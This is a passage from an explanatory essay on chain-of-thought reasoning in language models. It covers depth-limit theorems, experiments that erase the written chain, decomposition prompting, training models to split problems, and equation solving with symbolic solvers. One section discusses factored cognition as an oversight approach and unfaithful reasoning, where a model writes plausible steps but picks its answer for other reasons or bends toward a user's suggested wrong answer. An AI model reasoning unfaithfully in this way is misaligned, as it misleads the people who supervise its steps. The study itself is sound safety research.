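Feng and colleagues prove that, if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, transformers of fixed depth cannot solve this task directly at every size. For any prime, any number of layers and any polynomial limit on width, there is some m for which no transformer within those limits can directly answer every system with up to m unknowns. Adding layers may only raise the m at which this happens. They also prove that with written steps, a transformer with 4 layers and 5 attention heads per layer is enough for any m, and its width does not depend on m.

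### Why both results hold

The impossibility proof turns a problem that is already known to be hard into equations. The problem concerns a finite-state machine, a device that reads symbols one by one and moves between a fixed set of states according to a table. For some of these machines, deciding whether the final state is one of the designated accepting states is as hard as any problem in NC¹. Feng and colleagues introduce an unknown x(i, q) for every step i and state q, which should equal 1 if the machine is in state q after i symbols and 0 otherwise. The equations set x(0, q) to 1 for the starting state and to 0 for the others. They then state

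x(i, q) = the sum of x(i − 1, r) over all states r from which symbol i leads to q

The last unknown, x*, is the sum of x(n, q) over the accepting states, so it equals 1 exactly when the machine accepts the input.

Each of these equations depends on at most one input symbol, so a very shallow circuit can write them all at once. If a transformer could solve any such system in one pass, the circuit and the transformer together would solve an NC¹-hard problem within TC⁰, which contradicts the assumption. The unknowns can be ordered so that x* is the first token of the answer. Every unknown is 0 or 1 whatever the prime, and the same equations work for ordinary numbers, so the impossibility does not depend on modular arithmetic.

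For the positive result, Feng and colleagues construct the network explicitly. Its first layer counts the equations and elimination rounds in the text so far. The second checks which equation can serve to remove the next unknown, and the third works out whether the next token is a number, a variable or a symbol. If it is a number, the fourth layer fetches four coefficients from the previous round and computes

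new coefficient = a − b × c ÷ d

Here a is the old coefficient, b is the coefficient in the same equation of the unknown being removed, and c and d are the matching coefficients in the equation used to remove it. For the z term in the last equation of the second round, this is 1 − 4 × 1 ÷ 1 = −3, which equals 2 modulo 5. Four numbers modulo 5 have only 5⁴ = 625 combinations, so the network can look the result up. Therefore, although the whole solution is not easy to produce, each token is easy once the earlier ones are in the text.

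Feng and colleagues say that working modulo a prime loses no generality. That seems unjustified for their positive result, that a model can solve equations by writing steps, because ordinary fractions can grow longer with each round of elimination and no finite table covers them. A model would have to write out some of that arithmetic too, so the systems of equations people usually meet require a longer chain of steps than the theorem suggests.

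They also trained small transformers from scratch on systems with three, four and five unknowns. Three-layer networks trained on written eliminations were almost always right, even though a solution with five unknowns took roughly 500 tokens. Networks trained only on final answers did much worse, particularly on equations, even with four or five layers. These results agree with the theory but do not test it directly, because the theorem concerns systems that grow without limit. A large enough network could store the answers to all systems with five unknowns modulo a prime.

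Feng and colleagues also prove this contrast for arithmetic expressions with nested brackets. They show that writing steps lets a transformer of fixed size carry out a broad class of dynamic programming methods, which solve a problem by solving a series of overlapping sub-problems.

### How many steps are enough

Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how a transformer's computational power grows with the number of tokens it writes before answering. The table gives their results for an input of n tokens, ignoring constant factors.

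| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| log n | At most the problems that need about log n bits of memory, a class only slightly larger than TC⁰ as far as anyone knows |
| n | Any finite-state machine, and anything else that a Turing machine (a standard mathematical model of a computer) can do in about n steps |
| n² | Also whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links |
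| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time |

The results for n tokens or more use a slightly modified transformer, and the results on what shorter chains cannot do rest on standard conjectures. Still, chains of only about log n tokens seem to add little. For an input of 1,000 tokens, log n is about 10, and Merrill and Sabharwal know of no specific reasoning problem for which so few steps would help. Li and colleagues explain that if each written token has two possible values, ten tokens allow only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different chains, and a wide, shallow circuit can try all of them at once.

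Solving a system of m equations by elimination takes about m rounds, each of which rewrites m equations with up to m terms. The chain of steps therefore grows roughly as m³, while the problem contains only about m² coefficients. For large systems, a prompt that always limits the working to two lines is almost as restrictive as one that allows none.

Li and colleagues also prove that a transformer that writes T tokens can imitate any circuit with T gates. Each token records the output of one gate, and the next pass looks up the values that the next gate needs. Their construction builds the circuit's description into the network and uses a different network for each input length. The theorem therefore shows that written steps supply enough depth, but it assumes that the right procedure is already built into the network.

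Worked solutions also give a network more to learn from, so better results might not be due to depth. To test this, Li and colleagues trained small transformers to combine a sequence of permutations (rearrangements) of five objects. One group learned to write each partial result and read it back. Another received the same partial results as training targets but could not read its own outputs. Only the first group solved the task well. The second mostly scored about 20 per cent, the rate for guessing a number from 1 to 5. On addition modulo 7, which a shallow circuit can do, the second group could handle inputs of reasonable length even with few layers.

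### Taking the chain away

The impossibility result for equations rules out only a perfect record. At the size where a network fails, it could still be right about nearly every system without writing a step. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, a paper from September, look at average accuracy instead. They define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach on it:

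ceiling = the largest value of P(C(x) = y(x)) over all shallow circuits C

Here x is a random question of a given length, and y(x) is its correct answer. A shallow circuit is a TC⁰ circuit, with fixed limits on depth and size. It may use random bits.

Their necessity theorem applies to every transformer, whatever its training. Let the model write its chain, then replace the chain with text that does not depend on it, such as filler or a repetition of the question, and make the model answer. Its accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling. The replacement and the answer together take only a constant number of passes, and a constant number of shallow circuits in a row is still a shallow circuit. It follows that

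loss from erasing the chain ≥ accuracy with the chain − ceiling

He and colleagues tested this on a task with a known accuracy ceiling for models that write no steps. The input is a sequence of rotations from a set of 60, and the answer is the single rotation they combine to make. For long sequences the ceiling is the guessing rate of 1/60, or 1.67 per cent. This must again depend on the assumption that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, because the task is in NC¹ and an unconditional ceiling below 100 per cent would prove that conjecture. Small transformers that had learned to write the running result after each rotation were right every time, for sequences of up to 128 rotations. When the researchers erased these written results, the same networks scored between 1.48 and 1.88 per cent. This is a clear case of a test set-up hiding an ability, since the weights were identical and the scores fell to about the guessing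 rate.

Networks without a chain, trained with the correct running result at every position, kept track of about 8 rotations in a single pass with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. A pass can therefore handle more rotations than the network has layers, presumably because the network can combine neighbouring rotations in pairs. But for a given depth the number levelled off, however long the input was.

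He and colleagues tested four open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American school mathematics competition. They let each model finish its chain of reasoning, then edited the chain and forced an immediate answer. Replacing the chain with filler lowered the four models' accuracy on MATH-500 by 52 to 60 percentage points. The largest model, Qwen3-32B, lost 82 points on AIME 2024 and 69 on AIME 2025. Without a usable chain, the models still solved 13 to 33 per cent of MATH-500, and the largest model solved the most.

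Shuffling the sentences of the chain changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points. Even if the steps depend on one another, the model has already done them and only has to find the sentence that states the answer. Cutting the chain short supports this explanation. When Qwen3-32B kept only the first 25, 50 or 75 per cent of its chain on AIME 2024, it scored 13.3, 33.3 and 60.0 per cent, and the kept part already contained the answer for 15.8, 38.3 and 68.3 per cent of the problems.

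Shuffling the individual tokens was as harmful as erasing the chain, although the correct answer still appeared in 33 to 45 per cent of the shuffled chains. He et al. attribute this to the serial computation needed to put the tokens back in order. A simpler explanation is that nothing in the shuffled chains identified which of the many numbers was the answer.

These experiments are good evidence that current reasoning models work out their answers while writing the chain of thought rather than before it. They don't show that the problems can't be solved in a single pass, because nobody knows how many MATH-500 or AIME problems a model could solve that way. A model with different training might solve more of them without writing steps.

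### Small problems and missing shortcuts

A depth limit matters only when a problem needs more dependent steps than a model can perform in one pass, and many test questions need far fewer. The soccer problem needs only one substitution and one division. If a model gets it wrong without writing out steps, the more likely cause is that it never learned a reliable way to solve such problems in one pass.

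He and colleagues' own results include failures of this kind. When they described the rotation task in words to Qwen3-32B, it scored 62 per cent on sequences of four rotations with its full chain and at most 3 per cent without it. A trained network with only two layers could track about eight rotations in one pass, so depth alone is unlikely to explain the low score. Without a chain, the model did just as badly on two similar tasks that shallow circuits can solve perfectly. The theorems set only an upper limit, and here the models fell far below it for some other reason, although He and colleagues write that all their results match the theorems exactly.

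A proof that some network can write the right steps does not mean that training will find that network, as Merrill and Sabharwal point out about their own results. In one experiment, He and colleagues trained transformers to write only every k-th running result. None did better than guessing, although networks of the same depth had handled about 30 rotations in a single pass after more detailed training. Feng and colleagues had more encouraging results. Their three-layer network for arithmetic stayed above 95 per cent accuracy even when 30 per cent of its training examples had a missing step and a wrong token, and it also did well on expressions slightly longer than any in its training data.

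The theory implies that a prompt must let the model write the steps before the answer, but it does not explain why one prompt elicits those steps and another does not. Feng and colleagues explicitly set that question aside, and their proofs give no reason to prefer "Let's think step by step" to "Abrakadabra!". An instruction to give only the answer does little harm to a reasoning model that has already written a long hidden chain, but it can cause a model with no such chain to fail. Asking for equations is not enough if the answer must follow immediately, because the model then has to do the whole elimination in the passes that produce the answer, and some models have set up correct equations and failed to solve them.

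## Breaking a problem into parts

A model with room to write steps can still skip one or start on the wrong one. Decomposition prompts address this by having the model write out the sub-questions. For a problem x, the procedure is:

1. Split x into sub-questions q₁, q₂, …, qₖ.
2. Answer each qᵢ with some text Vᵢ in view, usually including the earlier answers, and call the result aᵢ.
3. Recombine a₁, …, aₖ into an answer to x.

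Breaking a problem into parts should help because models can often answer both halves of a question separately and still get the whole wrong. Press and colleagues described this problem in 2022 and called it the compositionality gap. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured it with two-step questions, such as the birth year of the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* (John Boyne, born in 1971). They counted how often a model failed the combined question after getting each step right separately. Across four tasks, the failure rate was 72 per cent for the smallest Llama 3 model and 39 per cent for the largest. These models had to answer immediately. The reasoning model o4-mini failed 18 per cent of the time, against 49 per cent for GPT-4o. If a prompt gets the model to write "John Boyne" first, the model no longer has to do both steps in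 one forward pass.

### Four prompting methods

The main methods differ in how they make the split and in what the model can see while it answers a part (Vᵢ).

| Method | Who makes the split, and when | What the model sees when it answers a part |
|---|---|---|
| Least-to-most | The model, all at once before solving anything | The earlier sub-questions and their answers |
| Self-ask | The model, one question at a time | The whole problem and its own reply so far |
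| Decomposed prompting | The model, one question at a time, using task types that a person defined | Only that part's input, with worked examples for its type |
| Plan-and-solve | The model, in a plan at the start of its reply | The whole problem, the plan and the steps so far |

In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) used one prompt to split a problem into parts and another to solve them. To join the last letters of "think, machine, learning", the model first lists "think", then "think, machine", then the full list. It solves these in order, with the earlier results included in the prompt, so the last step only has to add "g" to "ke". The original problem always comes last, so solving it also combines the earlier results.

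For grade-school mathematics, a single prompt with one worked example combined the two prompts. In the example, Elsa has 5 apples, Anna has 2 more than Elsa, and the question is how many they have together. The solution opens with "Let's break down this problem", lists two questions (how many apples Anna has and how many they have together), and answers them in order (2 + 5 = 7 and 5 + 7 = 12). The chain-of-thought prompt used for comparison contained the same example without the list of questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for code-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3. SCAN tests whether a model can turn commands such as "look thrice after jump" into sequences of actions.

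| Test | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, all problems | 60.87 | 62.39 |
| GSM8K, two steps | 76.68 | 74.53 |
| GSM8K, five or more steps | 39.07 | 45.23 |
| Last letters, 4 words | 84.2 | 94.0 |
| Last letters, 12 words | 31.8 | 74.0 |
| SCAN, long commands | 16.2 | 99.7 |

Decomposition helped most when the test problems were much longer than the worked examples and could be split mechanically. On the letter task, more examples would not have made chain-of-thought prompting as accurate as decomposition, since a prompt with eight examples still scored only 38.4 per cent on 12 words. On GSM8K, most of the difficulty is in finding the split. Zhou and colleagues report that once a person wrote the decomposition, the model could solve almost every problem it had failed. However, the person had then done much of the reasoning.

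Self-ask, from the 2022 paper by Press and colleagues, has the model write a follow-up question, answer it and decide whether it needs another. The model does all this in one reply, so later questions can depend on earlier answers. Least-to-most prompting instead has the model list all the subquestions before answering any of them.

*Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi et al., 2022) divides the work among several prompts. One prompt, the decomposer, writes the next sub-question and labels it with a task type. A conventional program sends the sub-question to a separate prompt for that type and adds the answer to the decomposer's record. To join the first letters of "Jack Ryan", the decomposer writes one sub-question to get the words, a second to get the first letter of each, and a third to join the letters with a space. The prompt that picks out letters doesn't include the original request.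 A person can improve that prompt without changing the others, or replace it with a conventional program. A prompt can also call itself. To reverse a long list, for example, the model keeps halving it until each piece is short enough to reverse reliably.

When the task was to join letters from names, this method's accuracy stayed close to 100 per cent as the number of words grew. A single chain of thought that spelled out the same procedure did worse, so using separate prompts helped in itself. Another of the paper's gains has little to do with reasoning. On GSM8K, a second call to GPT-3 that only read the answer off a finished chain raised the score from 36 to 50.6 per cent. This call mainly repaired compliance errors, because the usual marking program looks for a number after the words "answer is" and misses correct chains that end differently.

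*Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used no worked examples and replaced "Let's think step by step" with two sentences: "Let's first understand the problem and devise a plan to solve the problem ..." With text-davinci-003, a later GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy on GSM8K from 56.4 to 58.2 per cent and the average over six mathematics tests from 70.4 to 72.9. A longer version, which also asked the model to extract the variables and calculate carefully, averaged 76.7. That figure is slightly inflated because, on tests such as GSM8K, the researchers tried several wordings and reported the best. Asking for the variables without a plan scored only 50.5 per cent on GSM8K.

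Wang and colleagues also sorted the errors on 100 GSM8K problems. A step was missing from 12 answers with the original instruction, 10 with the plan and 7 with the longer version. Misunderstandings of the problem were far more common and hardly changed (27, 26 and 27). A plan can make a model include a step it would otherwise skip, but it doesn't correct a misreading of the question.

All these scores come from GPT-3 models, so they are poor evidence about what an explicit split adds to a current reasoning model.

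### Factored cognition and faithful reasoning

AI safety researchers were interested in decomposition before these prompts existed, and accuracy was not their main reason. Factored cognition means breaking thinking into "many small and mostly independent tasks". Ought, a non-profit research group, introduces the idea in *Factored Cognition* with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes for a task and 100 assistants as capable and motivated as you are. They also have 15 minutes each, but they work so fast that you see their answers immediately. You can clearly do more with them than alone, and perhaps much more if each assistant also has 100 assistants. Ought calls working with the first 100 assistants a one-step amplification, and asks which tasks would remain out of reach after many such steps.

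In 2018 talks, Ought presented the project as work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Paul Christiano, then a member of Ought's board, was developing a related training method called iterated amplification. In this method, a model answers questions by breaking them into parts, learns to give the improved answers directly, and then serves as a stronger assistant in the next round.

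People might be able to supervise a system that breaks problems into parts even on tasks they can't judge as a whole. Ought contrasts outcome-based systems, which developers train on final results, with process-based systems, in which people supervise the individual reasoning steps. A person who can't tell whether a long investment plan is sound may still be able to check each small calculation and assumption in it. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, adds in its textbook that systems trained on such steps could themselves help people with evaluation and oversight. EleutherAI's *factored cognition* offered some early evidence that language models could work this way. GPT-3 performed arithmetic tasks that it could not otherwise do when the tasks were broken into parts.

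Checking the steps is useful only if the model's answer depends on them. Reasoning is faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model reached its answer. A model can write plausible steps but choose its answer for some other reason. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested whether decomposition makes unfaithful reasoning less likely, using a model from the Claude 1.3 family and 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four datasets.

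In one method, the model wrote and answered sub-questions in a single reply, much as in self-ask. In the other, factored decomposition, it answered each sub-question in a separate context that did not contain the original question. For example, to find out whether The Shins formed before Paramore, the model asks when each band formed, gets 1996 and 2004 from two separate calls, and then uses both dates to answer the original question.

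| | Chain of thought | Sub-questions in one context | Sub-questions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Answers that changed after a mistake was inserted in one step (%) | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer (points) | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

Answering sub-questions in separate contexts clearly reduced the influence of the user's suggestion. A call containing only the question of when The Shins formed has no hint of the user's preferred answer, although the final call still does. Answering the sub-questions in one context made the model even more susceptible to the suggestion than an ordinary chain of thought did, so the protection came from the isolation rather than the question-and-answer format.

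The results from inserting mistakes are harder to interpret, because the model continued its reasoning from each altered step and could notice and correct the mistake. The 9.6 per cent for chain of thought may therefore be low partly because the model corrected mistakes, and not only because it ignored its reasoning. But when Radhakrishnan and colleagues cut the reasoning short instead, the answers from separate contexts again depended most on the missing steps. Together, the tests are good evidence that isolation improves faithfulness, at least for this one model.

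Factored decomposition was 4.2 points less accurate than chain of thought. Some sub-questions made no sense without the original question, and the model sometimes repeated them unchanged instead of adding the missing context. Factored decomposition still beat few-shot prompting without written reasoning, which scored 79.7 per cent.

### Training models to divide and conquer

Developers have mostly trained models to reason in one continuous chain, and a prompt that requires them to split a problem into parts can disrupt this reasoning. Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning Elevates Test-Time Scalability*, found that most of the models they tested did worse when they had to split the problem first. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average score on four sets of competition mathematics fell from 5.6 per cent to 0.4 per cent, though this drop probably includes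 many cases where the model failed to follow the prompt's instructions.

One study used reinforcement learning to train models to split problems. For each training problem, the model writes four different splits, each with at least three sub-problems, and then eight full solutions for every split. A solution receives a reward if its final answer is correct. The sub-problems receive no direct reward because they have no reference answers. A split loses its reward if a program cannot read it, if it is too short, or if none of its solutions is correct while another split led to a correct one. The minimum length was necessary because, without it, the model gradually stopped writing useful sub-problems and went back to solving the original problem directly.

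The table shows average accuracy for the stronger of the two models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507.

| | Ordinary chain | Split first |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.7 | 40.2 |
| After training | 37.5 | 46.1 |
| After training on hard problems with higher token limits | 49.9 | 51.3 |

After training, splitting problems first scored 8.6 points higher than using ordinary chains (46.1 against 37.5). Liang and colleagues emphasise this gain, but it overstates the benefit, because training with ordinary chains had made the model worse than before. The gain over the untrained model's ordinary chains is 3.4 points. With higher token limits, ordinary chains improved too and the difference shrank to 1.4 points. The advantage was larger when the model had 32 attempts at each problem. It solved 81.6 per cent of problems at least once if it split them first, against 76.9 per cent with ordinary chains.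 Different splits probably lead the model to try different approaches.

The trained model followed its own splits only loosely. Only 42.6 per cent of its replies labelled every sub-problem as the format required. When the researchers rewarded only replies that labelled them all, the rate rose to 92.1 per cent, but accuracy fell from 51.3 to 45.2 per cent.

Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning*, used sub-questions only during training. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write sub-questions, rewarding it when a solver given those sub-questions produced at least one correct answer in several attempts. They then trained a solver from the same starting model. If the solver did badly on a problem, it tried again with the sub-questions as hints and learned to reproduce its correct solutions without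 them. The solver averaged 26.5 per cent on eight mathematics tests, compared with 20.9 for the starting model and 23.4 for the same model after ordinary reinforcement learning. On three other models, the gain over ordinary reinforcement learning was 0.7 to 1.2 points.

These sub-questions hardly break the problem into parts in the usual sense. In one problem, 28 of 50 students are in a mathematics competition, 21 are in a science club and 6 are in neither, and the question is how many are in both. The trained model's two sub-questions are how to apply set theory and how to set up equations between the sets. Neither produces a result that a later step could use. Together with the loosely followed splits in the other study, this suggests that a split can help by pointing the model towards an approach, even if the model never solves the parts one by one. All the models trained in the two studies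 had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, so the gains may not carry over to the largest models.

### Where decomposition fails

The split itself may leave out a necessary part, include a question that nobody could answer in isolation, or impose an order on parts that depend on each other, as the two unknowns in the soccer problem do.

A model can split a problem well and still get one part wrong. One SCAN command includes "run around right thrice", which requires twelve pairs of a right turn and a run, because "run around right" means four pairs. The model worked out the four pairs correctly, but then wrote nine instead of twelve for the full phrase.

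A model can solve each part correctly and still combine them wrongly. In another command, the model translated both halves correctly but put them in the wrong order because it treated "after" as "and". In most of the errors on the last-letter task, the model likewise found the right letters but dropped or repeated one when it joined them, for example by adding "w" to "dte" and getting "dte".

Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, counted how often each type of failure occurs when models reason freely. They gave models short records of chess, poker, dice and blackjack games with some hidden, invented rules, and asked them to work out the rules. Reasoning models did worse on the invented rules than models that answered without long reasoning. On one chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were right 55 to 65 per cent of the time,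 while the reasoning models were right less than 25 per cent of the time. Two people classified the failed reasoning chains of three reasoning models. The table pools the three models' counts.

| Game | Failed chains | Bad split | Error in solving a part | Faulty summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 3,659 | 4.7% | 90.5% | 4.8% |
| Texas Hold'em | 445 | 12.1% | 82.0% | 5.8% |
| Dice | 151 | 6.0% | 89.4% | 4.6% |
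| Blackjack | 191 | 7.9% | 87.4% | 4.7% |

Errors in solving the parts were the most common, but the boundaries between error types are debatable. The most frequent solving error was unnecessary arithmetic, such as treating the suits of cards as numbers. This could equally count as asking the wrong question, which would make bad splits much more common. A "faulty summary" means that the model stopped reasoning too early or too late, so the figures do not show how often the model combines correct parts wrongly. The proportions could be different in tasks with clearer sub-questions.

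Jin and colleagues also describe reasoning as a series of corrections. If e is the distance between the model's current belief and the right answer, each step gives

new e = (1 − γα) × old e − γ × noise

Here α measures how well the sub-question targets the remaining error, and γ measures how far the model moves in response to the result. Ignoring noise, a step with γ = 0.5 and α = 0.8 removes 40 per cent of the error. With the same γ, an irrelevant question (α = 0) removes none, and a misleading one with α = −0.4 increases the error by 20 per cent.

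They conclude that there is an ideal number of steps, beyond which more reasoning does harm. This does not follow if all steps are equally good, because the expected squared error E then obeys Eₖ = ρEₖ₋₁ + c, with ρ and c constant. Each change in E is ρ times the previous change and has the same sign, so the error either keeps falling or keeps rising. For long reasoning to help at first and hurt later, the later steps have to be worse, which is plausible but needs separate evidence.

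All the fixes changed either the prompt or the output limit. A template made the model list the relevant objects, propose rules and test them on new cases. Worked examples without arithmetic discouraged the most common solving error, and a limit of 1,000 tokens cut off long chains of reasoning. Together, these fixes raised accuracy on several invented rules in chess and dice by 20 to 40 per cent and put the reasoning models ahead of the others in most games. The combination did not always beat the best single fix. The template helped most in chess and blackjack, and the worked examples helped most in dice and poker.

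### How errors add up

Suppose a problem has eight parts and a model gets each one right 97 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent and any error ruins the answer, the chance of a correct answer is

0.97⁸ ≈ 0.78

To reach 95 per cent overall, the model would need to get each of the eight parts right about 99.4 per cent of the time. Splitting can still help at lower accuracies. If the model solves 60 per cent of such problems without splitting them, splitting improves the result once accuracy on each part exceeds about 93.8 per cent, since 0.938⁸ ≈ 0.60.

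Checking each part before going on improves these odds. Suppose a check catches 80 per cent of errors and never rejects a correct answer, and the model gets one new attempt at any part that fails the check, again with a 97 per cent chance of success. Each part is then right with probability 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.8 × 0.97 ≈ 0.993, and all eight are right about 95 per cent of the time.

The simple calculation also underestimates accuracy where the final answer can be right despite a mistake. If the model dated The Shins to 1998 instead of 1996, it would still correctly conclude that they formed before Paramore. In the experiment with inserted mistakes, only about a third changed the final answer, even with separate contexts. If natural errors behaved the same way, the effective error rate per part would fall from 3 per cent to about 1 per cent, and the overall figure would rise from 78 per cent to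 92. In a long calculation with a single numerical answer, a mistake is much more likely to change the result.

For a given accuracy per part, the model is more likely to get all eight parts right if its errors on different parts are correlated than if they are independent. In the extreme case, one misreading of the problem spoils all eight parts or none of them, and the model gets everything right 97 per cent of the time. But correlation between repeated attempts at the same part makes checking less effective. If the model answers each part three times with independent errors and keeps the majority answer, each part is right about 99.7 per cent of the time and all eight are right about 98 per cent of the time. If all three attempts always make the same mistake, voting has no effect and all eight are still right only 78 per cent of the time.

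Chaudhury, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty*, give an example in which five sampled solutions all reach the same wrong answer, so a check based on disagreement misses the error. They have the model rank its own solutions several times and treat unstable rankings as a warning. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on MATH-500, adding this signal to disagreement raised a score for detecting unreliable answers from 0.816 to 0.843, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The improvement is modest, and the model is still judging its own work. Substituting an answer into the conditions of the original problem is a more independent check, because a wrong value will usually violate one of them however many samples agree on it.

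## Writing equations for the whole system

A model can also start from the conditions of a problem instead of returning to them for a final check. In this declarative approach, it writes equations for the whole system before solving any of them. Step-by-step methods require the model to decide which calculation to do first, which is the hard part of some short problems.

He-Yueya and colleagues give a good example. Bob tells Alice that if she gives him 3 apples and then takes away half of his apples, he will have 13 left. How many does he have now? The only known total comes at the end of the story, so anyone who calculates step by step has to work backwards, doubling 13 to get 26 and then subtracting 3 to get 23. With a chain-of-thought prompt, code-davinci-002 (the GPT-3 version that Zhou and colleagues also used) added 3 to 13 and then doubled the result, which gives 32. It made the same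 mistake when the prompt called for a Python program. When the prompt called for equations, it wrote the equivalent of

b = 3
c = a + b
d = c ÷ 2
d = 13

where a is the number of apples Bob has now. The equations follow the order of the story, and together they give a = 23. In a Python program, the last line would only overwrite the value of d. As an equation, it is what determines a.

### Five rules and a symbolic solver

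He-Yueya and colleagues put five rules at the top of their prompt:

1. Each sentence introduces a variable or states an equation.
2. The last sentence names the variable that holds the answer.
3. An equation may contain only variables that the solution has already introduced.
4. Each quantity has only one variable.
5. The solution uses every number in the question.

Three worked examples follow. The model marks its variables and equations with double square brackets, and SymPy, an algebra package for Python, solves the equations. The rules are meant to prevent particular failures, such as giving the same apples two names, which would leave the solver with one unknown too many. The fifth rule keeps the model from dropping a condition, but it would mislead the model on a problem with an irrelevant number.

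The table gives the percentage of problems solved. The algebra set consists of 222 problems from two textbooks, without geometry, graphs or inequalities.

| Prompt | GSM8K | Algebra textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, 8 examples | 62.5 | 45.3 |
| Chain of thought, 3 examples | 58.9 | 47.9 |
| Python program, 8 examples | 70.2 | 51.7 |
| Python program, 3 examples | 73.3 | 56.2 |
| Equations and solver, 3 examples | 66.0 | not tested |
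| Equations and solver, 3 examples and the rules | 69.4 | 76.3 |
| Single expression and solver, 3 examples | 57.5 | not tested |
| Equations and rules, model gives the number itself | 22.4 | not tested |

On the textbook problems, writing equations scored 20 points higher than the best program-writing prompt, far more than the roughly 6-point margin of error for a set of this size. Programs scored 4 points higher on the grade-school problems, most of which a model can solve by calculating in the order of the story.

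The single-expression prompt asked the model to write the soccer problem in the form a = (10 − 3) ÷ 2. This is hardly declarative, because the model has to rearrange the equations internally before it writes anything. He-Yueya and colleagues compare this prompt's 57.5 per cent with the 69.4 per cent for full equations, but only the full-equations prompt included the five rules. Without the rules, full equations scored 66.0 per cent, which is a fairer comparison and still shows a clear advantage for writing the system out one relation at a time.

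He-Yueya and colleagues take the most striking result, the fall from 69.4 to 22.4 per cent, as evidence for using an external solver. In the worked examples for that prompt, however, "a = 3.5" comes straight after the equations, with no solving steps. The model therefore had to do all the algebra in the few forward passes that produce the answer. Because the experiment removed the solver and the written steps together, it cannot show which of them mattered.

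### Solver, written steps or neither

In *SatLM*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested formulating a problem and solving it separately on the same model. They had the model write a declarative formulation, then tried three ways of getting an answer from it. The table includes GSM-SYS, a subset of GSM8K whose human-written solutions use systems of equations, and CLUTRR, a test about family relationships.

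| Method | GSM-SYS | GSM8K | CLUTRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 21.0 | 22.2 | 41.2 |
| Chain of thought | 46.5 | 62.7 | 40.8 |
| Declarative formulation, then the answer at once | 26.6 | 23.7 | 40.7 |
| Declarative formulation, then written solving | 54.5 | 63.2 | 48.9 |
| Declarative formulation, then a symbolic solver | 69.4 | 71.7 | 68.3 |

On GSM8K, writing equations and then answering immediately scored 23.7 per cent, close to the 22.4 per cent that He-Yueya and colleagues found and hardly better than using no equations. Passing the equations to a solver added 48 points, while having the model solve them in writing added 39.5. Most of the drop in the earlier experiment therefore came from leaving out the solving steps. The solver mattered more on GSM-SYS, where written solving achieved only about two thirds of the solver's gain.

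The table also shows that when the model solved the problems itself, writing equations first added 8 points over ordinary chain of thought on GSM-SYS and on CLUTRR, but only half a point on GSM8K as a whole. This is decent evidence that the declarative formulation helps on its own, at least for this model, and that the benefit depends on the problem.

For each test, Ye and colleagues then read 40 of the model's failed written solutions to problems that the solver had answered correctly. On GSM-SYS, 72.5 per cent of the failures were planning errors, where the model chose a wrong sequence of steps, and the rest were calculation errors. On the other two tests, calculation errors were slightly more common (57.5 and 52.5 per cent), although the paper describes most failures as planning errors.

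### Logical constraints

The same method works for conditions that contain no numbers. Ye and colleagues divide problem solving into parsing the text, planning the steps and executing them. In a chain of thought, the model does all three. When the model writes a Python program, it does the parsing and planning, and the computer only executes the program. In SatLM, the model only parses the text, and the solver Z3, which handles logical statements as well as equations, plans and executes the steps.

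One of the examples comes from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Five students each visit Montreal, Toronto or Vancouver. Sharon and Paul visit different cities, Hubert and Regina visit the same one, Lori goes to Montreal or Toronto, and if Paul goes to Vancouver then so does Hubert. Nobody is alone in a city. Must it be true that if anyone visits Montreal, Lori does? The model translates each condition into a formula. "Nobody is alone", for example, becomes

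for every student s there is another student t with visits(s) = visits(t)

The solver then searches for an arrangement that satisfies every formula but makes the proposed conclusion false. If Lori and Sharon go to Toronto and the other three go to Montreal, all the conditions hold but Lori is not in Montreal, so the conclusion need not be true. The puzzle doesn't indicate which student to place first, so a model that reasons in prose has to find a good order itself.

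On the LSAT questions, accuracy rose from 23.5 per cent with chain of thought to 35.0 with the solver. On ProofWriter, a test of chained logical deductions in simple English, it rose from 80.1 to 99.7. The solver is exact in both cases, so the low LSAT score must come almost entirely from faulty translation. The wording of a law school exam is evidently harder to turn into formulas than ProofWriter's simple rules.

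A solver can also report when formulas contradict each other, as x = y + 1 and y = x + 1 do, or allow many answers, as x = y + 1 with x > 0 does. On GSM-SYS, the solver returned no answer to 10 per cent of the problems for reasons like these. It was right on 77.1 per cent of those it answered, compared with 45.2 per cent for Python programs, which nearly always returned a number. This check catches only a minority of the mistakes. On another 20.6 per cent of the problems, the solver returned a wrong answer without warning because the model had written a consistent system that described a different problem.

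### Are equations easier to write than programs?

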